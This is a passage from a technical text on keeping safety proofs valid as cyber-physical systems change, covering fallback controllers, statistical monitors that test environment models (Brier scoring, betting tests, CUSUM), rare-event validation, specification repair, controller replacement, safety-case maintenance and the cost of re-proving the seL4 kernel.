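After a monitor raises an alarm, the system still needs a controller. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that operators could upgrade control software while it ran. In Simplex, a complicated controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, better-understood fallback controller while the fallback can still keep the system safe. ModelPlex monitors can make this decision. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), unlike Simplex monitors, they come with a proof and check the whole model rather than just the controller's commands.

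A bad command is easier to handle, because the fallback can replace it before it has any effect. When the physical world departs from the model, the monitor detects this only through its effects. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had acted when the departure began, but by the time of the alarm "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". In the tank simulation, the extra water raised the level by 0.1 in one control cycle, in a tank with a maximum of 1. If the tank had been 95% full and the controller had been holding the level steady, it would have overflowed before the alarm.

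The prediction monitor can prevent this by leaving a safety margin, but only if engineers know a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that no safety guarantee is possible without such a limit. That limit is also an assumption that can become outdated.

The fallback also depends on assumptions. Draining the tank works only if the outlet is clear. At the crossing, the 9.6 s deadline holds only if the train can slow by 1 m/s every second. If wet leaves halve that rate, the brakes must take effect within about 2.5 s. A fallback is therefore most useful when it relies on few assumptions and does not share the one that has just failed. For example, a barrier that falls under its own weight when the power fails relies on gravity instead of the power supply. It still does not protect anyone from a train that the sensors fail to report.

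Fallbacks also suit temporary faults better than permanent changes. If the railway raised its speed limit to 50 m/s without updating the monitor, every train at the new limit would make an emergency stop or come close to one. Staff would probably disable the monitor within days. Repeated alarms therefore need to reach both the fallback controller and someone with the authority to revise the specification.

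### When disconnecting is the dangerous response

Stopping is usually a safe response on a railway, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a grid cannot pause while engineers investigate. A single solar plant can disconnect to protect its equipment, but this relies on the assumption that the grid can manage without it, which the plant's designers may never have written down.

Germany found with its 50.2 Hz rule that this assumption can fail for all the plants together even when it holds for each one. Suppose a grid has 1,000 solar plants of 5 MW each and can replace a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. If each plant disconnects by mistake in one hour out of a thousand, and the mistakes are independent, the grid loses about 5 MW in a typical hour. If one disturbance makes every plant disconnect by mistake at once, the grid loses 5,000 MW. During the Blue Cut fire, a distorted voltage wave caused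 inverters to shut down together in this way.

Engineers need to check a device's response against the requirement for the whole grid, assuming that every similar device responds at the same moment. They can also make a device wait and measure again, as one manufacturer did after the Blue Cut fire, or have it reject readings that look implausible. But the limit on plausible readings is also an assumption, and it was too narrow in the Airbus A300 whose displays went blank.

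## Testing whether the environment model still predicts

Some proofs assume a probability instead of a fixed limit. Suppose the crossing's safety argument assumes that one train in ten runs at top speed. If that rate is correct, three trains in a row will all run at top speed once in a thousand times, and fifty trains in a row will include none at top speed about once in 200 times. Neither observation refutes the assumption, so an engineer has to judge how much of a discrepancy is due to chance.

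Many controllers depend on a table of probabilities. One such table is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. It is like the model behind ACAS X, but without the choice of advice. Tools can prove from such a model that, for example, the system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a dangerous state. That figure holds for the real system only while the real probabilities match the table.

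### Scoring the predictions

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, judge a model by how well it forecasts the next state. By "alignment" they mean the fit between a model and the system it describes. Before each step, their monitor looks up the model's probabilities for the next state. After the step, a scoring rule turns the prediction and the outcome into a number. One of the two rules they use is the Brier score:

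score = Σ (y(x) − o(x))²

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x. The predicted probability of x is y(x), and o(x) is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. If the model gives the next train a 0.1 chance of running at top speed, the prediction scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if the train does so and 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it doesn't. The average score is 0.18 if one train in ten runs at top speed, and 0.34 if two in ten do.

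The Brier score is proper, which means that no prediction has a better expected score than the true probabilities. But the score also depends on how predictable the system is. If only one train in twenty were fast, the average would fall to 0.10, so the model would score better than before even though it was now wrong. An average score should therefore be compared with a reference value, such as the 0.18 that the model implies.

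The average observed so far also differs by chance from the average expected score, which is what the monitor is meant to estimate. The monitor puts an interval around the observed average. It stores the number of steps t, the average score Ê and a running total N of squared deviations, and repeats the following at every step:

1. Calculate the new score s.
2. Add 1 to t and (s − Ê)² to N, then update Ê to include s.
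3. Calculate g = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ), where δ is the error probability the engineer has chosen.
4. Calculate ε = [√(2.13Ng + 1.76σ²g²) + 1.33σg] / t, where σ is the range of the scoring rule, 2 for the Brier score.
5. Report the interval from Ê − ε to Ê + ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value at every step of an unlimited run. An ordinary 95% interval gives that assurance only for a single time fixed in advance. If an engineer recalculated one every day for years, some of the intervals would almost certainly miss the true value. The extra terms in g widen the interval to allow for this repeated checking. The guarantee holds even if the real probabilities change, but the monitor must observe the system's full state.

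Suppose two in ten trains at the crossing are fast from the day the monitor starts, and δ is 0.05. By this formula, the interval shrinks enough to exclude 0.18 after roughly 500 trains, or about two weeks at forty trains a day.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on eight Markov chains from the benchmark suite of PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They altered each model in two ways and measured how many observations the monitor needed to tell the altered model from the true one. When they replaced each probability by its reciprocal, which makes likely outcomes unlikely, the monitor needed an average of between 29 and 52 observations. When they added random noise of up to 0.05 either way, it needed between 71 and 105 observations on five of the chains and could not decide within 1,000 observations on the other three. The monitor takes about a quarter of a millisecond per step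 even with a million possible outcomes, which is fast enough for most uses.

In those tests the monitor scored the difference between two models' predictions on the same observations. A railway does not have the true model, but it could compare the model in the proof with one that engineers refitted last year. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, one of the two predicts better. The model in the proof must stay fixed during the comparison, because a controller that keeps refitting its own model can still predict well while drifting away from what was proved.

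Only some wrong predictions matter to the proof. Henzinger and colleagues describe a model with a group of safe states that the system supposedly never leaves. An unexpected move within the group is harmless, but a move out of it invalidates the safety argument. Their weighted monitor counts moves out of the group more heavily, and it exposed the faulty model sooner than the unweighted one did. In another example, the model was wrong only about states that were irrelevant to the property, and the weighted monitor correctly detected nothing. An engineer has to choose the weights because the researchers have no systematic way to derive them from a specification.

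### Betting against the model

A different kind of monitor replaces the score with a wager. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it at every step. Before the step, the bettor names a payoff e(x) for each possible next state x. The outcome then multiplies the money by its payoff, so that after t steps the bettor's wealth is

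W = e(x₁) × e(x₂) × … × e(x_t)

The bettor may choose any payoffs, as long as the bet is fair, meaning that its expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution the model allows. The bettor starts with one unit, and the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100 units.

The models in this work give a range for each probability instead of a single value. A probability estimated from limited data is almost certainly slightly wrong, so a monitor that tested for the exact value would eventually raise a pointless alarm. Tools can prove that a property holds for every probability in a range, so the monitor needs to react only when the true probability is outside that range.

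The false-alarm guarantee follows from the fairness of the bets. Suppose the model is right and the bettor stops once their wealth reaches 1/α. Fair bets don't raise expected wealth, so it never exceeds the initial 1. If the chance of ever reaching 1/α were greater than α, that possibility alone would contribute more than α × 1/α = 1 to the expected wealth, which is impossible. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most α, however long the monitor runs. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any fair bets, including ones that the bettor keeps changing in light of past outcomes.

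For models whose ranges form polytopes (shapes with flat sides, including simple intervals), Kurečka and colleagues prove that any monitor with a false-alarm guarantee has a betting counterpart that keeps the same guarantee and raises its alarm at least as early in every run.

### The wind example

Their main example is a robot that moves left or right along a line of cells. In the model, the robot moves in the intended direction with a probability anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise slips one cell the other way. The real environment has a wind blowing to the right that the model omits. With this wind, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.95.

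Suppose the robot always tries to move right. A bettor names a payoff of 1.1 if it succeeds and 0.4 if it slips. The expected payoff is highest, within the model, when the success probability is 0.85, and it is then 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995. The bet is fair. In the real wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.95 ln 1.1 + 0.05 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

per step. The alarm at α = 0.01 needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 103 steps. The bettor does best by dividing each true probability by the nearest one the model allows, which gives payoffs of 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and 0.05/0.15 ≈ 0.33. Log-wealth then grows by 0.051 per step and the alarm comes after about 91.

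The growth rate of log-wealth determines the detection delay, so a bet with a high expected payoff can still be a poor choice. For example, a bet that pays 1/0.85 for success and nothing for a slip is fair under the model and has an expected payoff of about 1.12 in the wind, but the first slip reduces the wealth to zero.

That rate falls quickly as the real probability approaches the edge of the permitted range. The delays below assume the best bet in each case and α = 0.01.

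| True chance of moving right | Growth of log-wealth per step | Steps to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0507 | 91 |
| 0.90 | 0.0109 | 423 |
| 0.87 | 0.0016 | about 2,800 |
| 0.86 | 0.0004 | about 11,500 |
| 0.85 or a little less | none | no alarm, since the model allows it |

Halving the distance from the range multiplies the delay by four or more. Reducing false alarms by lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

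The table's results are optimistic because they assume the bettor knows the true probability. The fixed payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4 suit a change to 0.95, but they lose money if the probability has risen only to 0.90. A practical monitor has to learn what to bet from the outcomes it observes, or divide its money among many strategies and let the successful ones grow. Kurečka and colleagues divide the money among 300 randomly drawn strategies and prove that the loss from not knowing the best one grows only logarithmically with time.

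### What the bets depend on

The kind of information used to learn the bets matters as much as the amount of data. In a 13-cell version of the wind example, Kurečka and colleagues compared monitors that learned their bets from different information. The robot tries to move left nine times out of ten, and α is 0.05.

| What the bets depend on | Average steps to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities (for reference only) | about 130 |
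| The predicted probabilities and the robot's position | about 350 |
| How probable the model considered the outcome | about 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and direction | about 2,100 |

The slowest monitor can in principle detect any discrepancy, but it has to learn the wind separately in each cell, even though the wind is the same. The monitor that observes the robot's position can combine evidence across cells, because the positions before and after a move show which way the robot went.

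A monitor that uses only the probability the model assigned to each outcome can fail completely. Suppose the robot tries to move left half the time and right half the time. In the wind, moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. The average is 0.75, exactly the middle of the model's range. Outcomes to which the model assigns a probability of 0.25 occur a quarter of the time overall, so the monitor can't detect the error however long it runs, even though the model is wrong about every move.

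Something similar could happen at the crossing. If 15% of northbound trains and 5% of southbound trains ran at top speed, the overall share would still be one in ten. A monitor that ignored direction would not detect this difference, which could matter if slow farm vehicles mostly crossed ahead of northbound trains.

Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 test instances, each combining one of 23 simulated environments, a way of making the model wrong and a type of model, with 300 runs of 10,000 steps per instance. In the 148 instances where the model was right, the share of false alarms stayed below their 5% limit in every one. They judged detection on the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm. Their mixture of strategies missed 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for a monitor based on scores and 21.5% for one that made separate estimates for each state. On the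 grid worlds, where wind caused the mismatch, adding the robot's coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which the mixture detected it.

Those coordinates helped because the test's designers knew that the missing factor was wind. An engineer who does not know what might change has to guess which information will reveal it. The light railcar and the traffic signal at the crossing show how hard that guess can be.

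### When the model was right for years

Both groups tested models that were already wrong when the run began. An obsolete model was right when engineers adopted it and may have stayed right for decades, and a long record of accurate predictions can delay the alarm.

The interval of Henzinger and colleagues covers the average score since the start. If the share of trains running at top speed is one in ten for ten years and then doubles, the new scores have to outweigh 146,000 old ones. By the formula above, this takes about 5,300 trains, or more than four months, instead of two weeks.

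A careless bettor does far worse. While the robot's moves to the right succeed with probability 0.75, the payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4 reduce log-wealth by 0.158 per step, 3.5 times as fast as the wind later raises it. The bettor therefore needs three and a half years to recover from each year in which the model was right. A bettor who learns mostly stops betting while the model fits, and so loses much less, but an estimate based on ten years of data adjusts slowly when the data change.

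Classical change detection deals with this by forgetting. Its best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for quality control in factories. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, describe it in terms of betting. If L is the payoff of the latest bet, the statistic M follows the rule

new M = L × max(old M, 1)

Whenever the wealth has fallen below 1, the bettor starts again with 1. This erases losses from the years when the model was valid, so the alarm after a change comes about as soon as it would for a bettor who started on the day of the change. If engineers know the probabilities before and after the change, no method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. Gary Lorden laid much of the theoretical groundwork for such results. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and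 Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that he came to the subject partly through work with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

A CUSUM monitor keeps restarting its bet with fresh money, so if its threshold is fixed, a lucky run will eventually trigger a false alarm. The engineer can control only how often this happens. Shin and colleagues prove that with a threshold of 1/α, false alarms come at least 1/α steps apart on average. A threshold of 100 limits a plain betting monitor to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but for a CUSUM monitor it guarantees only an average of at least 100 steps between false alarms, or two and a half days of trains.

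Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, instead let the threshold rise as the monitor runs. If the threshold grows as a power of time, the chance of any false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the monitor runs. The detection delay then grows with the log of time, and they prove that no method can avoid this growth.

Another solution, from *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), is to keep some of the original money in reserve. The monitor opens new betting accounts at intervals and gives each a smaller share than the last, so that the shares never add up to more than 1. An account opened after the change has no losses from before it.

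To compare the delays, suppose the robot makes forty moves a day, always to the right, and each move succeeds with probability 0.75 for ten years before the wind starts. All four monitors use the payoffs of 1.1 and 0.4.

| Monitor | False alarms | Approximate delay after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One account, never restarted | At most a 1% chance of any, ever | 514,000 moves (35 years) |
| CUSUM, fixed threshold | At least ten years apart on average | 266 moves (7 days) |
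| CUSUM, rising threshold | At most a 1% chance of any, ever | 646 moves (16 days) |
| A new account every day from a reserve | At most a 1% chance of any, ever | 480 moves (12 days) |

For one crossing, a false alarm every ten years is probably acceptable, and the fixed threshold is quickest. An operator with a thousand crossings would get false alarms every few days and might accept a longer delay to avoid them.

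In all the versions that restart, how fast log-wealth grows still determines the delay. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026), a theoretical paper, proves that for independent observations this rate also determines how fast the shortest achievable delay must grow as false alarms become rarer. Small changes therefore take a long time to detect, whatever algorithm is used.

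### Monitoring the step that the proof uses

Giacobbe and colleagues test only the property of the model that a proof depends on. Some proofs about random systems rest on a supermartingale certificate, a function of the system's state whose expected value falls by at least a set amount at each step. In their example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and at each step moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 back with probability 1/4. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, which falls by 0.005 per step on average, enough to prove that the robot will arrive. The monitor uses a betting test to check whether the certificate falls as fast as the proof requires.

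If a repair made the robot slip less often, the model's probabilities would be wrong, but the proof would still hold and this monitor should not raise an alarm. If a slope made the robot slip more often, the condition would fail on the slope. The robot might still arrive, but the proof would no longer guarantee it. Whether the proof still holds is closer to what an engineer needs to know than whether every prediction is accurate.

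Small violations remain hard to find. In a simulated control system, a 20% loss of the controller's input led to an alarm in all 50 runs, with median delays between about 1,350 and 2,260 observations. After a 5% loss, which broke the condition at every step, each of the three monitors tested raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs.

They also tested violations that began partway through a run. A monitor that weighted all its retained scores equally took a median of 3,204 observations to detect them, while a mixture that favoured recent scores took 668. When the violation was present from the start, the mixture took only slightly longer than equal weighting, so favouring recent scores seems worth the small delay wherever the environment might change.

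Detecting violations confined to some states required weighting the observations differently. In a simulated building with an 8% loss of heating, the condition failed in about a quarter of the observations but held on average. Only the monitor that gave more weight to observations from similar states detected the violation. It did so in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations.

### Events too rare to count

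All these methods need outcomes that occur often enough to provide evidence, but safety requirements often concern events that should almost never happen. If an event occurs at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After n hours without an event, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing this way that the rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion hours without an event, or about 342,000 years.

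Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion about software by a different calculation. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a given time without failing should expect an even chance that it will run for as long again. An even chance of a billion more hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free operation. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially believe the claim before the test.

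Critical systems on airliners are actually required to meet the one-in-a-billion figure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not absurdly strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Pooling data from many sites shortens the wait but does not remove it. A thousand identical systems accumulate about 88 million hours in ten years. If none of them has an event, the engineer can conclude only that the rate is below about 3.4 in 100 million hours, and that limit is still 34 times the target. The calculation also assumes a constant rate. If traffic or equipment changes substantially every ten years, the old hours no longer reflect current conditions, and the engineer can never collect enough new ones before the next change.

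Simulation can supply far more hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test is trustworthy. This seriously limits simulation as a check on an environment model that may be out of date, because a simulator built from that model repeats its assumptions in every run. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, which would be some of the most useful evidence on the subject.

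A betting monitor reacts strongly to a rare event, but only after it has occurred. If the model allows one collision in a billion hours, a collision within ten years has a probability of less than one in 10,000, so the monitor could raise an alarm immediately after the first one.

Monitoring the common events that combine to produce a rare one is usually better than monitoring the rare event itself. In the earlier example, a train at top speed coincided with one of the slowest vehicles driving onto the crossing at the last moment once in 20,000 trains. If the share of fast trains doubles, a monitor that counts only these coincidences would need about 240,000 trains, or more than 16 years, to detect the change at α = 0.01 with the best bet. A monitor that counts fast trains would need about 104 trains, or less than three days.

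The engineer multiplies the probabilities of the two events, which assumes they are independent. If a new timetable put the fastest trains in the hour when farm traffic uses the road, the two events would coincide more often even though each was as common as before. A monitor could include the hour of the day, just as the robot's monitor included coordinates, but someone would first have to suspect that the hour mattered.

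## Revising the specification and its proofs

Once the railway's engineers know that trains run at 50 m/s, they have to change something. They may need to rewrite the specification, install a new controller, correct the safety case and prove the result again. At each stage they can hide the problem by assuming whatever they can no longer guarantee.

Sometimes no new controller can help. A train at 50 m/s arrives after 24 s, but the crossing needs 27 s to clear whatever the controller does, so the railway has to change the equipment. Moving the detector out to 1,500 m, for example, gives 30 s and restores the 3 s margin. The old proof then works again with two numbers changed. In other systems, a controller with different behavior can handle the change, and software can search for one.

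### Weakening an assumption

Georgescu and colleagues wrote such a search for specifications in GR(1) (Generalised Reactivity of rank 1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic. Linear temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □p means that p is true at every moment, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment. □◇p means that however long one waits, p will be true again.

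Building a controller from an arbitrary formula in linear temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. GR(1) allows only statements about how things start, what may happen at each step, and what must happen again and again, which makes the time polynomial in the size of the model. A specification is realisable if some controller can keep every guarantee whenever the assumptions hold.

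Their main example is an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a bus, the shared wiring on a chip. The devices request access with the signals r1 and r2, and the arbiter grants it with g1 and g2. The signal a is true while the bus is active and becomes false if a third party locks the bus.

| | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | Device 1 eventually gets access after a request | □(r1 → ◇g1) |
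| Guarantee 2 | Device 2 eventually gets access after a request | □(r2 → ◇g2) |
| Guarantee 3 | Nobody gets access while the bus is locked | □(¬a → (¬g1 ∧ ¬g2)) |
| Guarantee 4 | The two devices never have access together | □(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) |
| Assumption | The bus is never locked | □a |

Suppose somebody locks the bus. If the engineers only delete the assumption, the specification becomes unrealisable, because the bus might stay locked for ever and guarantee 1 would then require the arbiter to grant a request that guarantee 3 forbids. An earlier repair method, by Titus Buckworth and colleagues, deletes guarantee 3 as well, which produces an arbiter that ignores the lock.

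Georgescu and colleagues replace □a with □◇a, which means that a locked bus always becomes active again. The arbiter can wait for that moment, so all four guarantees still hold. But the new assumption is harder to monitor, because no finite record can refute it unless the engineers add a deadline.

They also mention the assumption □((g1 ∨ g2) → a) as a repair that keeps all the guarantees. This formula, which requires the bus to be active whenever anyone has access, is the contrapositive of guarantee 3. The repair therefore assumes what the arbiter was supposed to ensure. An arbiter that grants access while the bus is inactive makes the assumption false and so still satisfies the specification.

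The final specification their algorithm produced for the arbiter has the same flaw. Besides □◇a, it assumes that nobody requests or receives access while the bus is locked. Assuming that nobody receives access makes guarantee 3 redundant, and the assumption that nobody requests it is based on a single observation in which nobody happened to do so.

### Five small cases

The algorithm can weaken a formula by adding a condition to its "if" part, adding an alternative to its "then" part, or changing "now" to "eventually". It first weakens the assumptions until they allow what the system observed. If no controller can then keep the guarantees, a checker returns a sequence of environment moves that defeats them, and the algorithm weakens the guarantees to permit that sequence. It repeats the check and the weakening until the specification is realisable.

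Georgescu and colleagues compared the results with a baseline that only deletes formulas.

| Case | What contradicted the assumptions | Specifications examined | Did deletion cost a guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter | The bus was locked | 831 | Yes |
| Lift | All three call buttons were on at once | 21 | No |
| Mine pump | Methane and high water occurred together | 4,571 | Yes |
| Traffic light, one road | A car did not move off at green | 12 | Yes |
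| Traffic lights, two roads | Waiting cars disappeared at red | 21 | No |

Georgescu and colleagues judge their own result better in all five cases. They rank results with stronger guarantees higher and, where the guarantees are equal, those with stronger assumptions. Researchers usually prefer weaker assumptions, because a controller that assumes less works in more conditions. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one observation gives little information about how the world has changed, and that loosening an assumption in the wrong way may force engineers to give up a guarantee later.

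That is a fair argument when every available repair keeps some assumption. It does not apply to the lift or the two-road traffic lights, where deleting the violated assumptions left all the guarantees achievable. The controller never needed those assumptions, and once they are deleted, the specification no longer depends on them being true.

The method is also slow. The mine pump has only three variables, yet the search went through 4,571 specifications. Georgescu and colleagues say that engineers can use the method only in advance, by guessing which assumptions might fail and preparing replacements. The search uses only variables already in the specification, so it could not have added one for the light railcar or the queue at the crossing.

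### Who may weaken a guarantee

In the mine, the pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because the pump could ignite the gas. The engineers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no controller can keep both guarantees, and dropping either one makes the specification realisable again. The formulas don't show which guarantee to drop. That choice requires someone who knows that methane is explosive and can judge flooding to be less dangerous, and Georgescu and colleagues accept that an algorithm should pass both candidates to such a person. That person might instead weaken the first guarantee, so that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane.

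They then report that their algorithm found a specification better than both candidates, which made this decision unnecessary. Their summary lists its guarantees as unchanged, but the version in their appendix has a weaker rule about methane. That version also assumes that methane and high water never coincide *while the pump is running*, although the controller decides whether the pump runs.

Suppose both dangers appear while the pump is off, and the methane then clears. The rule about water requires the pump to be on at the next step, and the rule about methane requires it to be off. A controller can avoid this contradiction only by running the pump while both dangers are present, which makes the assumption false and frees the controller from its guarantees. Therefore, only a controller that risks an explosion can realise the printed specification. The algorithm did not avoid the choice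 between flooding and explosion, and an engineer who trusted the summary would not have known to review it.

Georgescu and colleagues point out that the people responsible for large industrial specifications may not understand the details well enough to rank hundreds of guarantees. They suggest deriving the ranking from principles stated in ordinary language, such as the law or the manufacturer's priorities. This could shorten the list of candidates, but someone with authority over the requirement still has to approve the one that goes into service. The regulator had that role for Spain's voltage rules, and the FAA had it for aircraft altimeters.

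### Replacing a controller in service

Railway engineers can often install a new controller while the line is closed. If the system cannot stop, the new controller has to take over partway through the old one's work. *Morpheus* (Saur, Guha and colleagues, 2015) describes how replacing a controller can go wrong in a computer network. If an operator halts the old controller and starts a new one, the new one may lack the firewall's list of blocked machines and let their traffic through. Similarly, a crossing controller restarted while a train is between the detector and the road could treat the line as empty and raise the barriers.

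Saur and colleagues have programmers write a function that calculates the new controller's starting state from the old one's last state. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs*, a paper on drones, describes a method that computes such a function together with the new controller, and proves that the change is safe. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) sets these conditions:

1. The function gives a starting state for every state the old controller could be in, because the swap may come at any moment.
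2. The old specification stays in force until the new controller signals that it has stopped following it.
3. At every moment, the system is under control to achieve the old specification or the new one.
4. The new controller never blocks an event that it does not control, and never gets stuck.

The new controller can thus take over while still following the old specification, and switch to the new one when it is safe. Suppose the railway keeps its 40 m/s trains, adopts the 10 s clearance rule and installs a second detector at 1,500 m. A train that passes this detector takes at least 37.5 s to arrive, which is 10.5 s after the crossing is sure to be empty. But suppose that when the controllers are swapped, one train is already 1,300 m away and the barriers are still up. Even if the new controller closes them at once, that train can arrive after 32.5 s, only 5.5 s after the crossing is sure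 to be empty. This satisfies the old 3 s guarantee but not the new rule, which can apply only from the next train onwards.

Engineers can prepare for changes they foresee. The method in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) computes a separate safety controller in advance for each basic requirement, listing every safe command in every state. When the requirements change during operation, the software allows only commands that all the relevant controllers allow. It must also keep the system from entering any state where those controllers have no allowed command in common, for example where one allows a robot to go only left and another only right.

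Nobody has a general solution for changes that engineers did not foresee. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) calls keeping provable guarantees in a changing environment one of the field's central open challenges. Preparing a robot for every possible change can make it inefficient, but if it only reacts after a change, there may be no behaviour left that satisfies the specification.

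### Tracing a change through the safety case

The safety case also has to change, and it may run to thousands of pages in which one figure supports claims in many places. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid draw the argument as a diagram so that engineers can trace the effects of a change through it. They use the Goal Structuring Notation, which divides claims into smaller claims until each rests on a piece of evidence, and places assumptions and other context beside the claims that depend on them.

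Their procedure has five steps:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or context in the diagram that it challenges.
3. Follow the links to every claim that might be affected.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Repair it from the highest damaged claim downwards, until everything rests on evidence again.

They consider recognition very hard in practice. In one of their examples, a buzzer warns a train driver of danger, and the safety case assumes that the driver will respond. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The equipment would still work, so the people who maintain the safety case would receive no fault report.

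Kelly and McDermid give fixed rules for the third step. A challenge to evidence spreads up to the claims that the evidence supports, and a challenge to context spreads to the claim beside it and to everything below that claim. The rules flag too much by design. If the crossing's speed limit stood beside the top claim, raising the limit would flag even the claim that the barriers close within 12 s. An engineer can dismiss that flag, and Kelly and McDermid advise writing down why, so that later engineers can check the decision.

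Kelly and McDermid give the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in under 5 s. Analysis of its program gave a worst case of 2.7 s, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 s. If someone then finds a flaw in the analysis tool, the 2.7 s claim is no longer supported. The tests still support the 5 s claim with time to spare, so the engineers can rerun the analysis on a corrected tool without treating the flaw as an emergency. If the new worst case were 2.9 s, they would change only the 2.7 s claim and not the claims above it. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, because it absorbs damage that would otherwise reach the top of the argument.

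Engineers can repair an argument by weakening a requirement, restricting the context or finding more evidence. All three are legitimate if somebody approves them openly. For instance, restricting the crossing's context to trains below 40 m/s repairs the argument if the railway enforces that limit there, but not if it only edits the document.

A repair can also cause a problem elsewhere. With the detector at 1,500 m, a goods train at 10 m/s would keep the barriers down for 150 s before it arrived, instead of 120 s. More drivers might then lose patience and drive around the barriers, which would undermine the assumption that no vehicle enters once they have closed. Kelly and McDermid therefore put every repair through the same steps as the original change. Their diagram might not show this danger, because it includes only the dependencies that somebody has drawn.

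### Anticipating which changes matter

Engineers could save work by knowing in advance which changes would cause problems. In *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, Jaradat and Bate doubt that engineers can just list future changes, because such lists omit some changes and include others that hardly matter. Their method uses the fault tree to rank components by how much each one's failure probability could rise, relative to its present value, before the system missed its target. Developers then write safety contracts for the components that can tolerate only a small increase and are likely to change.

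In one example, the computer that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes has two identical systems, each with a failure probability of about 2.17 × 10⁻⁴, of which the electronics account for 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The probability that both fail is (2.17 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the other causes brings the estimated probability of losing the braking commands to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, below the limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵.

On these figures, the electronics of one system could become nearly a thousand times less reliable before the total reached the limit. If the electronics of both systems deteriorated equally, the total would reach the limit when each had become about 37 times less reliable. Identical parts of the same age may well deteriorate together, but a contract for one part explicitly assumes that no other part changes. An extended version of the method divides the margin among several components, as the railway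 and the highway authority could divide the crossing's 3 s.

Jaradat and Bate concede that the method is less useful for software, whose failure probability is hard to estimate. The method also ranks only events already in the fault tree, so a new kind of train would not appear on the list until somebody added it.

### The cost of proving again

After the engineers revise the specification and the safety case, they turn to the proof. If the proof represents the changed quantity with a symbol, as the crossing's inequality does, they only need to check the new value. Otherwise they have to repair the proof.

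The longest record of such repairs comes from seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. Its developers proved that about 7,500 lines of C code match a formal specification. They used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of the proofs people write. The first version, finished in 2009, took about 20 person-years of work on proof, including the tools, and about two on the kernel itself. When the kernel changed during that work, the effort needed to redo the proofs varied widely.

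| Change to the kernel | Size | Cost of proving again |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A call that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the code modified, 37% added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A single-use permission to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

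The last change was a small code edit that required a lot of proof work. The kernel created and deleted these permissions during ordinary operations, which contradicted facts about permissions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. Changing one such fact meant proving the new version for every operation. An engineer estimating the work needed to correct a false assumption should therefore count the proofs that use it rather than rely on the size of the code edit.

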